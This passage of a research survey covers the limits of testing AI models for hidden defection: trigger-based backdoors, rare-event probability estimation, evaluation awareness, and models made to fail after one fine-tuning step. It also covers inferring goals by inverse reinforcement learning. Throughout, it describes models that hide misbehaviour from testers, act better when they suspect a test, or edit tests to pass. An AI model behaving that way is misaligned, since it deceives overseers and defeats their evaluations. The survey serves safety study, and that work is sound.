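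The guaranteed error is large almost entirely because δ and ε differ. If triggers were as rare in use as in testing, the formula would guarantee an error of only about one in four million. The theorem doesn't show that such differences arise, but they can arise without deception. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include little snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly.

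A tester can apply test results to actual use by limiting how much the inputs differ between the two. If no input is more than R times as likely in use as in testing, then the defection rate in use is at most R times the rate in testing. With R = 1,000, the model could pass a million tests without defecting and still defect in three of every thousand uses. For the model that defects only when given the factors of RSA-2048, R could exceed 2^900, and no feasible number of tests would help.

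The adaptive bound extends the q/N argument to many triggers. A random hash function selects the trigger set, so each new query hits it with probability ε, whatever the earlier answers were, and m queries hit it with probability at most mε. But a random set also contains, on average, a fraction ε of the inputs the model receives in deployment, so the guaranteed error is proportional to ε, not δ. The theorem shows that choosing queries cleverly works no better than choosing them at random when triggers have no pattern, but it doesn't cover a model that looks safe in testing and causes frequent harm later.

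Srivastava uses computational hardness to make triggers common in use but hard for a tester to find. An input is a pair (x, y), and it is a trigger if F(y) = x, where F is a one-way function with a trapdoor, a secret that makes it easy to invert. Whoever controls the model's surroundings has the trapdoor and can find a matching y for any x, so every input in use is a trigger. A tester who can compute F can make triggers too, by picking y and setting x = F(y). The theorem therefore assumes that the tester can't compute F, and Srivastava acknowledges that the result fails otherwise.

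Even with that assumption, the proof has a gap. A one-way function is hard to invert on random outputs, but its value at a special input may be easy to guess. RSA, the best-known trapdoor function, raises y to a fixed power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number. Since 1 to any power is 1, the pair (1, 1) is a trigger for every key, and a tester could try it. The proof needs a function whose values the tester can't predict, such as a pseudorandom function with a secret key. The signature backdoor avoids this problem because its proof holds even if the tester can read the verification code.

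Srivastava's white-box result is more optimistic, but it depends less on access to the weights than the paper suggests. The tester has a probe that uses the model's internals to classify inputs as triggers or not. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of triggers it catches plus the share of other inputs it clears, minus 1. If it catches 85% and clears 95%, γ is 0.8. Estimating the average loss to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence then takes about 61,700 samples from actual use and about as many from testing.

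The black-box testers in the other results have no samples from use. If they did, they could average the loss over those samples, and by Hoeffding's inequality 738 of them would give the same accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore comes from seeing real inputs rather than from seeing inside the model. Measuring how many triggers the probe catches also requires known triggers. And the method estimates losses from the test samples, but if triggers are one in a million, 61,700 of those samples would usually contain none.

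### Extrapolating from the worst test results

Even if a model never misbehaves during a test, the tester can learn about its risk by measuring how likely each query was to elicit a bad output. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure these probabilities and use them to forecast the highest probability across a much larger set of queries.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 elicits the behavior with probability 10^(−6), and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten. That gives about 10^(−2.7) for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%, for the riskiest in 100,000. To extrapolate this way, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest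 scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts such a line for a broad family of distributions.

The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, the method forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer to any of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. For the probability of one specific harmful answer, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

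Another experiment used 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned choice the more likely one.

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they never forecast more than about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Their method also assumes that risk rises smoothly from the typical query to the worst one. A deceptive model can break that assumption even when the query distribution stays the same. If one query in a million is a trigger, a test set of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of containing one. If it contains none, the ten highest scores all come from queries on which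 the model behaves well, and the line fitted to them describes only its ordinary mistakes.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up the first benchmark for this problem. The task was to estimate how often a given token would be the model's top choice on random input. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of input, such as strings of Spanish words or Python code. For each model and kind of input, they chose 256 tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion runs. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

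Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, under which the rare output is more common, and corrects for the difference. Suppose an output appears once in a billion draws. If the new distribution makes every input that causes it a million times more likely, the output appears once in 1,000 draws, and the tester counts each appearance as a millionth. Wu and Hilton found such distributions by using the model's gradients to see which tokens make the rare output more likely.

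The main alternative to importance sampling is activation extrapolation, which uses ordinary inputs instead of searching for ones that cause the output. It records the model's final internal activations on these inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part as if they were independent. From 65,536 runs this gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the tester counts how many would produce the target token. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

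That ranking depended on Wu and Hilton adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because the search had found no input that produced them. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate the probabilities.

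Parulekar and Liu propose reaching the rare event in stages. Their method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a higher threshold. If one in ten passes each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion. On the same benchmark, their method was more accurate than activation extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, apart from a near tie on one model under one measure. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation scored better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate, partly because it samples from a fitted approximation of the model's activations.

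Other recent work fixes the prompt and estimates how often the model's random choice of words leads to a bad answer. Angell and colleagues sample from a copy of the model made less safe by adding a vector to its activations, then reweight the answers. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Small changes in wording had large effects on the estimates. For the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10^(−12) for one request and 1.5 × 10^(−3) for a paraphrase, about 300 million times higher. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about similar prompts, even for a model with no backdoor.

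Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered copy by changing its weights, which lets them estimate the probabilities of much rarer events. They tested the method on over 300 events. Most were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in the output, because they could calculate the true probability of such events independently. For probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−7), the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the compute used to train the copy. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10^(−7) were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability on average. In their tests, the approach of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which makes successive changes to a sampled text, found no events rarer than about 10^(−5).

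Liu and colleagues pause the model partway through many answers and use more of the remaining budget to continue the promising ones, which requires no altered copy of the model. Suppose 2 of 100 partial answers look promising. The method might continue 50 copies of those two, each counting for 0.0004 of the total probability, and 50 copies drawn from the other 98, each counting for 0.0196. The two groups keep their original shares of 2% and 98%, so the final estimate is unbiased however the method decides which answers look promising.

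### What a deliberate defection does to these estimates

An unbiased method can still give nearly every tester a wrong estimate. For example, a method that returns 0.001 in one run out of 1,000 and zero in the rest has an average of one in a million, but a tester who runs it once will almost certainly see zero. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of their method depends on how well its signal separates partial answers that are leading to the event from those that aren't.

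Most of these methods need a signal of that kind. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling follows gradients, Parulekar and Liu's stages need activations that come partway to the target, and Yang and colleagues train their copy on a smooth stand-in for the event. Accidental failures often provide such a signal, because a prompt that resembles a bad one tends to raise the probability of a bad answer a little. But if a model checks for an exact password, a prompt with 127 of 128 bits right gets the same answer as one with none right, unless the check leaks information, as Shamir's three-bit example did when the tester entered fractions.

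Activation extrapolation doesn't require finding a trigger, but it assumes that activations on rare inputs are recombinations of activations on ordinary inputs. If the part of the network that carries out the defection is inactive on every sampled input, the method has no data about that part to extrapolate from.

If the trigger is in the prompt, methods that fix the prompt can miss it, because the probability of a defection on any prompt without the trigger may be exactly zero. These methods are better suited to a model that defects at random, say once in a million answers to any prompt. Even then, the altered copy has to defect in the same ways as the original. Angell and colleagues steer their copy towards complying with harmful requests, which might not make it more likely to sabotage code. They also warn that a strongly misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that the judge doesn't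 recognise.

Yang and colleagues describe a related failure that is hard to notice. Their altered copy may learn to produce the event in a few ways and almost never in others. The samples can still pass the usual check, which compares the weights of those that show the event, even when the ways the copy rarely produces account for most of the true probability. A deceptive model with several triggers could cause this failure if the tester's search found only one.

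In discussing deceptive alignment, Wu and Hilton suggest choosing an input distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some probability, however small, and then estimating the probability that the model does something catastrophic under it. To show whether the model would ever do so, the estimate would have to distinguish zero from extremely small probabilities. For the model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048, the true probability under uniformly random prompts is below 2^(−1,000).

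It can be possible to estimate how rare defections are even when finding an example is not feasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit scrambled summary. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen hash, but if we treat the function as random, the probability that a random input gives that hash is 2^(−256). Similarly, someone who recognised the division check in the weights could calculate how rarely random prompts pass it without knowing either prime. The Alignment Research Center is trying to automate this kind of reasoning by estimating the probability of rare outputs from a network's structure, though its proven results so far are for networks with random weights.

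A very wide distribution also includes many prompts that would confuse an aligned model, and accidental failures on these prompts could easily outnumber the defections. Wu and Hilton therefore require a definition of catastrophe so strict that no model could meet it by accident.

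## Tests a model can recognize, and models that change after the test

An estimate of how often a model defects applies to the inputs the tester drew and the weights the tester ran. But real inputs may look different from test inputs, and developers often keep training a model after testing it.

### Two models with the same test record

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls two models behaviorally equivalent under an evaluation if every possible record of the evaluation is as likely with one model as with the other. A record lists the tester's inputs and the model's replies. The replies may depend on a signal z, which is anything that hints that the model is being evaluated, such as the wording of the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation).

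Under the main theorem's assumptions, the tester sees only a finite set of interactions, models can respond to z, and two models act alike throughout that set but differently elsewhere. The theorem's conclusion is that no test confined to the set can tell those two models apart.

This conclusion adds little to the assumption that the two models act alike in the tests, as f and f* did in the four-bit example. It would hold even without the signal. The signal only explains why extra tests may not help, since they may all carry it.

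Santos-Grueiro simulated this with agents that cross a 10-by-10 grid containing deadly lava and a bridge. Every test layout has visible guardrails around the bridge, but only half of the layouts in use have them. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. An agent that merely needed guardrails to find its way could also pass the tests and fail in use, so this pattern doesn't show that an agent has a second aim.

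Santos-Grueiro also trained the Llama-3 model that changes its policy when it finds explicit marks of an evaluation. The training paired one system prompt with the label "refuse" and another with the label "comply". With these prompts, the model chose the intended label on every new request. With reworded system prompts, it gave a valid label in only a third of 2,880 cases, and all but one of those labels were "refuse". The switch depended on particular wording, so a tester who tried the original deployment prompt would see the second policy immediately.

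### How far behavior can differ between testing and use

Another of Santos-Grueiro's results has more content. Let R be a fair coin that decides whether the model is in testing or in use, and let Z be everything the model observes. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. The statistical distance between the model's actions in testing and in use is then at most

√(2·I(Z; R)).

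In the grid example, the guardrails carry about 0.22 units of information (measured with natural logarithms), which allows a gap of up to 66 percentage points. To guarantee a gap of at most one point, the tester would have to keep the information below 0.00005 units.

A similar argument works when computing time is limited. Suppose an efficient judge can recognise defections. Then running the model on an input and applying the judge to the output is an efficient way to guess whether the input came from a test. The advantage of this method is the difference between the defection rates in testing and in use. If no efficient procedure can tell test inputs from real ones with an advantage above 1%, those rates differ by at most one percentage point.

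Even if a few classifiers can't tell tests from real use, the model may pick up on a cue that they miss. Drawing the tests from real use is more reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misaligned behavior made by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. But recorded traffic can't supply tests for dangerous situations that have not yet occurred.

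### Whether current models notice evaluations

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Forkast, a news site, reported that the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from a later model, GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort.

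GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra, according to the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, so counts based on that reasoning may miss more cases.

To look for awareness of being tested inside the model, Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools review each audit transcript and a judge score it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness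 changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

In a small experiment that measured the effect directly, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When a line at the start of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the extra line, so 34% is not an estimate of how often it cheats in real use.

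These findings show that test awareness is common and can make a model look better than it is, but they are far from showing that a model could hide a second policy from its testers. If Mythos 5.2 recognised 43% of audits and defected in all the others, auditors would see it defect in 57% of audits. A deceptive model would be safer waiting for a sign of real use that testers can't imitate. The percentages also don't measure how often the same models suspect a test during ordinary use. If they did so equally often and in the same situations, their suspicion would not be evidence that they were in a test.

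Both companies acknowledge the uncertainty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. In a September update to its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Learning theory offers some protection when real inputs differ from test inputs. In selective prediction, a learner may decline to answer. The simplest method is to answer only when every hypothesis that fits the examples gives the same answer. A learner that does this is never wrong, provided the right rule is among the hypotheses it considers. Suppose it knows that the right rule is either f or f* and has seen only strings that begin with 0. It then answers on those strings and abstains on strings that begin with 1.

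This rule can abstain far too often. One case is the class of functions that output 1 on a single 20-bit string. After a thousand examples labelled 0, any of the other million or so strings could still be the one labelled 1, so the learner abstains on all of them.

In 2020 Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Omar Montasser showed how to abstain less by tolerating a few errors. Their method also works for checking a model g that gave the right answer on n random test inputs, if g and the aligned model both belong to a class of VC dimension d:

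1. Collect a batch of real inputs. Nobody needs to know the right answers.
2. Search the class for a function that agrees with g on every test input but differs from it on more than a share ε of the batch, counting only inputs not yet set aside.
3. Set aside the inputs on which the two differ, and search again.
4. When no such function remains, let g answer the rest.

The search includes the aligned model, so when the search ends, g gives a different answer from the aligned model on at most a share ε of the batch. This holds even if an attacker who knows g chose the batch, whereas the voting defence needed a random trigger.

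The method also rarely sets aside inputs that resemble the tests. Each round sets aside more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Each function the method finds agrees with g on all n tests, so it differs from g on at most about d/n of test-like inputs, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Over all rounds, the method therefore sets aside at most about d/(nε) of these inputs. Choosing ε to be about √(d/n) makes the two limits equal.

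With an ε of 1%, the tester needs about 10 million test inputs if the VC dimension is 1,000, and about 10 trillion if it is one billion. Even with that many tests, up to 10,000 defections could get through in a batch of a million inputs. The search in step 2 is another obstacle. For neural networks, it would mean training a second network to match g on the tests and contradict it on the batch, and a suitable network might exist even if that training failed.

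If real inputs have a feature that the tests lack, and some functions in the class respond to that feature, the method may set aside every real input. The operator is then safe but has no usable model. To avoid this, the test designer must make tests resemble real use in every respect that functions in the class can detect.

### Certifying a batch as a whole

Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan introduced testable learning with distribution shift in 2024. A learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from a new source. It must either return a classifier with low error on the new source or refuse, and it may refuse only rarely when the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan gave efficient algorithms for several classes, including decision trees, when the training inputs follow a simple known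 distribution.

For example, suppose each input is a list of 20 entries, each +1 or −1, all lists are equally likely in the tests, and the aligned and deployed models are decision trees that each check at most two entries. If we score an input 1 when the trees disagree and 0 when they agree, the score is a constant plus a weighted sum of products of one to four different entries. There are 6,195 such products, and each averages zero over all possible lists. If each averages within 0.001 of zero in a batch of real inputs, the trees' rate of disagreement in that batch is within 0.8 percentage points of their rate in the tests. If real inputs have the same distribution as the tests, a batch of 28 million will pass this check at least 99% of the time.

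This check would miss a trigger that depends on a 128-bit password. Checking trees that test 128 bits would require averages of products of up to 256 entries, and there are far too many such averages to compute. The certificate therefore needs a simple class of models, as well as a sample of real inputs and a test distribution that the designer can describe exactly, and no such description exists for natural-language prompts.

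### The same function with different weights

A certificate about inputs doesn't cover a change in the weights. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that two networks can agree on every input and still diverge after a single step of further training. For example, two tiny networks can both compute x₁ + x₂ but diverge after each takes one gradient step of size 0.1 on the input (1, 0), with a target output of 1.1 and half the squared error as the loss.

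| | Plain network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | x₁ | x₁ − 200x₂ |
| Second hidden unit | x₂ | 200x₂ |
| Output | First unit + second unit | First unit + 1.005 × second unit |
| Output on (1, 0), before and after | 1 and 1.0301 | 1 and 1.0302 |
| Output on (0, 1), before and after | 1 and 1 | 1 and −1 |

In both networks, the step raises the first hidden unit's output weight from 1 to 1.01. On the input (0, 1), that unit is 0 in the plain network and −200 in the fragile one, so the fragile network's output falls by 2 and the plain network's stays the same. Before the step, no black-box test could tell the networks apart, but someone who read the weights could notice the large terms that almost cancel.

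The theorem generalises this trick. Bakman and colleagues fix a set of forbidden input-output pairs and call a model robust if no single gradient step of any size on the update data makes it produce one of them. In the proof, they write the network's final layer as a product of two matrices, W₂W₁, then replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, where A is an invertible matrix. The product stays the same, but the effect of a gradient step depends on A. Under mild conditions, some A makes the updated network produce a chosen forbidden pair, even if the update data are unrelated to it.

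A wider hidden layer gives more freedom in choosing A. Bakman and colleagues show that with h hidden units, one update can produce any h − 1 forbidden pairs at once, so a layer of 4,096 units could hide 4,095 of them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues used a similar freedom for the opposite purpose, to build networks that gradient descent can't change.

The theorem shows that a fragile network with the same outputs exists. It gives no reason to expect ordinary training to find one, and its construction tailors A to a particular update.

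### Language models that fail after one update

To test whether language models can behave this way, Bakman and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well with their current weights and badly after one gradient step on 32 harmless examples. They did this separately for refusing harmful requests, answering honestly, and withholding information the model was supposed to have forgotten.

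On one set of harmful requests, the altered Llama model responded safely 95% of the time before the step and 9% afterwards. Its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55% to 6%. The original model's results hardly changed after the same step. The failures also appeared when the step used other examples from the same collection, and mostly persisted when it used a different collection of general instructions. They largely disappeared when it used mathematics problems, so whoever prepares such a model needs to know roughly what the later training data will look like. The method also failed at the smallest step size tried.

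Unlike the networks in the theorem, these models didn't match the originals exactly before the update. On another set of harmful requests, the altered Llama model responded safely 93% of the time and the original 97%, so enough testing could have told them apart. Bakman and colleagues reply that an attacker could add any fixed benchmark to the data used to train the model to behave well.

They also measured how much a model can hide by training Llama to reveal random sequences only after an update. The number of sequences it could hide grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights they allowed to change.

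Bakman and colleagues leave open whether such extreme fragility arises without anyone training for it. Milder forms do occur. In work the paper cites, overfitting a model on as few as ten harmless examples undid its safety training. A developer can catch these failures by repeating the tests after each update, but a company that releases a model's weights can't test the updates its customers make.

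## Inferring goals from behavior

If developers knew what a model was trying to achieve, they could predict how it would act on inputs they never tested. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer that goal from the model's choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer picks a reward function, which scores each step an agent takes, and the agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible over time. In the inverse problem, researchers start with the policy and try to infer the reward function.

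### One policy, many rewards

Suppose a coding agent has a program that fails its tests. It can repair the program, which takes two steps, or try to edit the tests so that the broken program passes. The test file is locked, so trying to edit it uses a step and changes nothing. The agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing the repair, multiplied by a discount factor γ of 0.9 for each step of delay. Repairing at once is worth 0.9 and trying the edit once before repairing is worth 0.81, so the best policy is to repair.

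Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. In each state, the agent's action must be worth at least as much as every alternative, assuming the agent follows its policy afterwards. Each comparison is a linear inequality, and many reward functions usually satisfy them all. A constant reward always does, because it makes every action equally good.

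Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no amount of further observation rules out the constant reward, which they set aside as trivial. They also ignore differences of scale, since multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it never changes what the agent does.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change that also leaves the best policy alone. It gives each state s any number Φ(s), with zero for states where the task ends, and replaces the reward R with

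R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where action a takes the agent from s to s′. The agent gains a state's number on arrival and loses it on leaving. After discounting, these amounts cancel, so every path from the same start changes in value by the same amount.

In the example, let Φ be 1 for the half-repaired program and 0 for every other state. The new reward gives 0.9 for getting halfway and nothing for finishing, so repairing is still worth 0.9. It also subtracts 1 for abandoning the repair halfway, so the agent has no reason to stop there. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the best policy, and that rescaling is the only other change guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the environment. An observer who only wants to predict the agent can therefore mistake a reward for a shaped version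 of it and still predict equally well, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

### Rewards that diverge when one transition changes

Reward A pays the coding agent 1 for a working program, while reward B pays it 1 for passing tests, whether or not the program works. Suppose someone then unlocks the test file, so that editing it succeeds in one step and ends the task.

| First action | Locked, reward A | Locked, reward B | Unlocked, reward A | Unlocked, reward B |
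|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Edit the tests | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |

While the file is locked, the two rewards give every action the same value, so an observer could not tell them apart even from an agent's occasional mistakes. Once the file is unlocked, an agent with reward B edits the tests.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain possible after unlimited observation. A perfectly rational agent reveals only which actions are best. A noisily rational agent, which chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(β × its value) for some known β, also reveals how much better they are. Its policy determines the reward up to shaping and any change that keeps the average reward of each action the same. Rewards for transitions that can't happen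 can take any value, and A and B differ in these rewards. If the observer sees only the paths that an optimal agent takes, the rewards in states the agent never visits are almost unconstrained too.

Whether this matters depends on how the observer will use the inferred reward. In the same environment, any of the remaining rewards is enough to find the best policy. In a different environment, Skalse and colleagues prove that the inferred reward may give no information about any action whose effects have changed, even slightly. Suppose an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 0 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 1,000 and −1,000. If the probabilities shift to 51% and 49%, the first pair still averages 0, but the second averages 20, and larger numbers could give any average. This result requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as on the state and action.

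### Observing the agent in more than one environment

Unlocking the file is an experiment that separates A from B. Amin and Singh show how far experiments can go if the tester can create any environment from a fixed set of states, and the agent's reward depends only on the state it reaches:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose which of each pair to stay in. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and repeating it with the losers finds the worst.
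2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise.
3. Adjust α until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at α = 0.3, the state's reward is 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

One experiment can test many states at once, so about 30 experiments are enough to measure the rewards of 1,000 states to within 0.001. Estimates from a single environment can be much less accurate. Amin and Singh also simulated an agent in 10-by-10 mazes, with rewards of 10 in one square, 1 in five others and 0 elsewhere. Even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 for at least one square.

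Observing agents with different discount factors can also help identify the reward. Suppose a noisily rational agent with β = 1 goes left 73% of the time and right 27%. Going left must then be worth 1 more to it than going right, either because left gives a higher immediate reward or because it leads somewhere with better prospects. If a second agent with the same reward cares only about the next step and goes left half the time, the immediate rewards are equal. If the first agent's discount factor γ is 0.9, the place on the left must therefore be worth 1/0.9, or about 1.11, more to it than the place on the right.

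Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version for noisily rational agents whose reward depends on the state and action. For any values v(s) that an observer assigns to the states, exactly one reward explains the policy π:

f(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·Σ T(s′|s, a)·v(s′).

Here λ measures how random the agent's choices are, T gives the probability of reaching each next state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, which leaves 10 free. Observing two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or environments determines the reward up to a constant, provided these differ in suitable ways. If no action affected where an agent went next, changing only the discount factor would reveal nothing about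 future values. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition under which different discount factors are enough.

These results also assume that the observer knows how the agent discounts the future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that if the agent doesn't discount by a constant factor per step, for any reward there is another that produces the same behavior but has a different best policy under constant-factor discounting.

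For trained models, changing the environment is more practical than changing the discount factor. A tester can change a model's prompt and tools, but can't directly adjust how much weight it gives to future rewards. Training a second model with a different discount factor might also give it different goals.

### Separating the goal from the planner

All these methods assume a known link between the agent's reward and its choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where the planner p turns a reward R into a policy. The pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p such that (p, R) fits π, because p can be the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives.

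At least five pairs explain an agent that always repairs the program.

| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best plan | A working program |
| Chooses the worst plan | No working program |
| Follows its fixed policy whatever the goal | None |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do whatever its policy prescribes |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid doing whatever its policy prescribes |

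New environments can't separate these pairs, because each can reproduce the agent's choices in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that an assistant that had to serve the agent's goal would have no safe choice. Whatever the assistant did, some goal that fits the agent's behavior would make its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

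When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short piece of code turns any pair into its policy by running the planner on the reward, and another turns the policy into any of the last three pairs in the table. In any reasonable programming language, the shortest programs for those three pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both the planner and the goal takes only two minus signs, so simplicity barely distinguishes a goal from its opposite. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem.

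They also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest pair. For humans, the reasonable pair would have to specify every bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument, because a long description can still be the shortest way to produce the behavior, particularly if the brain does work by combining goals with biased planning. In that case the reasonable pair could be the simplest, but the reversed pair would be about as simple.

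The theorem hinders serving an agent's goal more than it hinders predicting the agent's behavior. An auditor who knew a model's whole policy could identify every defection without knowing its goal. Real auditors see only part of the policy, and pairs that fit that part can imply different behavior in the rest. If the coding agent still repairs the program after someone unlocks the file, it may be a competent agent with reward A, or it may be an agent with reward B that hasn't noticed the change. A more capable version of the agent with reward B would edit the tests.

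Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these, since they often agree about what others want. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can rule out the perverse planner but will misread systematic mistakes. For example, someone who always underestimates how long a job will take can look like someone who wants to be late. Other methods infer particular biases together with the goals, or start from noisy rationality and adjust the planner to fit the data. These methods work only if the real planner is among the candidates they include.

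Evidence about how the agent reaches its decisions can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet in poker against Bob, either to win his money or to flatter him by losing. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the estimate is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's confident manner and calls when the estimate is below one half, she wants to lose. But this inference requires knowing that a quantity inside the procedure represents her chance of winning.

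### Inferring the rewards of language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, but *IR³* (2026) notes that few have used them to audit models after training. *IR³* itself uses one to look for reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designer didn't intend). *Learning from Failures* (2025) focuses on pairs of outputs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, because these pairs narrow down the possible rewards most.

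In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) kept a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing a single reward. They collected a model's answers to the same prompts before and after training to make it less toxic. They assumed that the trained model's reward is usually higher for its own answer than for the earlier one, with a probability that depends on the size of the difference. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, and the distribution over the weights narrows with more pairs of answers. If a feature never differs within a pair, its weight stays uncertain, so the method can flag unfamiliar prompts for an auditor. This works only for features included in the auditor's description of the text.

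Bou and colleagues also checked the inferred reward by training the original model on it. Toxicity fell about as much as with the real reward, so the inferred reward is useful for training, but this result is weak evidence about the model's goal. In the coding example, training on either A or B while the file is locked would produce an agent that repairs programs.

### An agent that knows someone is watching

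Suppose the coding agent has reward B and sees that the test file is unlocked. It thinks there is a probability q that a tester is watching, in which case the tester would undo any edit and end the task without a reward. Editing is then worth 1 − q and repairing is still worth 0.9, so the agent repairs the program whenever q is above 10%. A tester who sees the repair and assumes the agent expected an edit to succeed will infer reward A.

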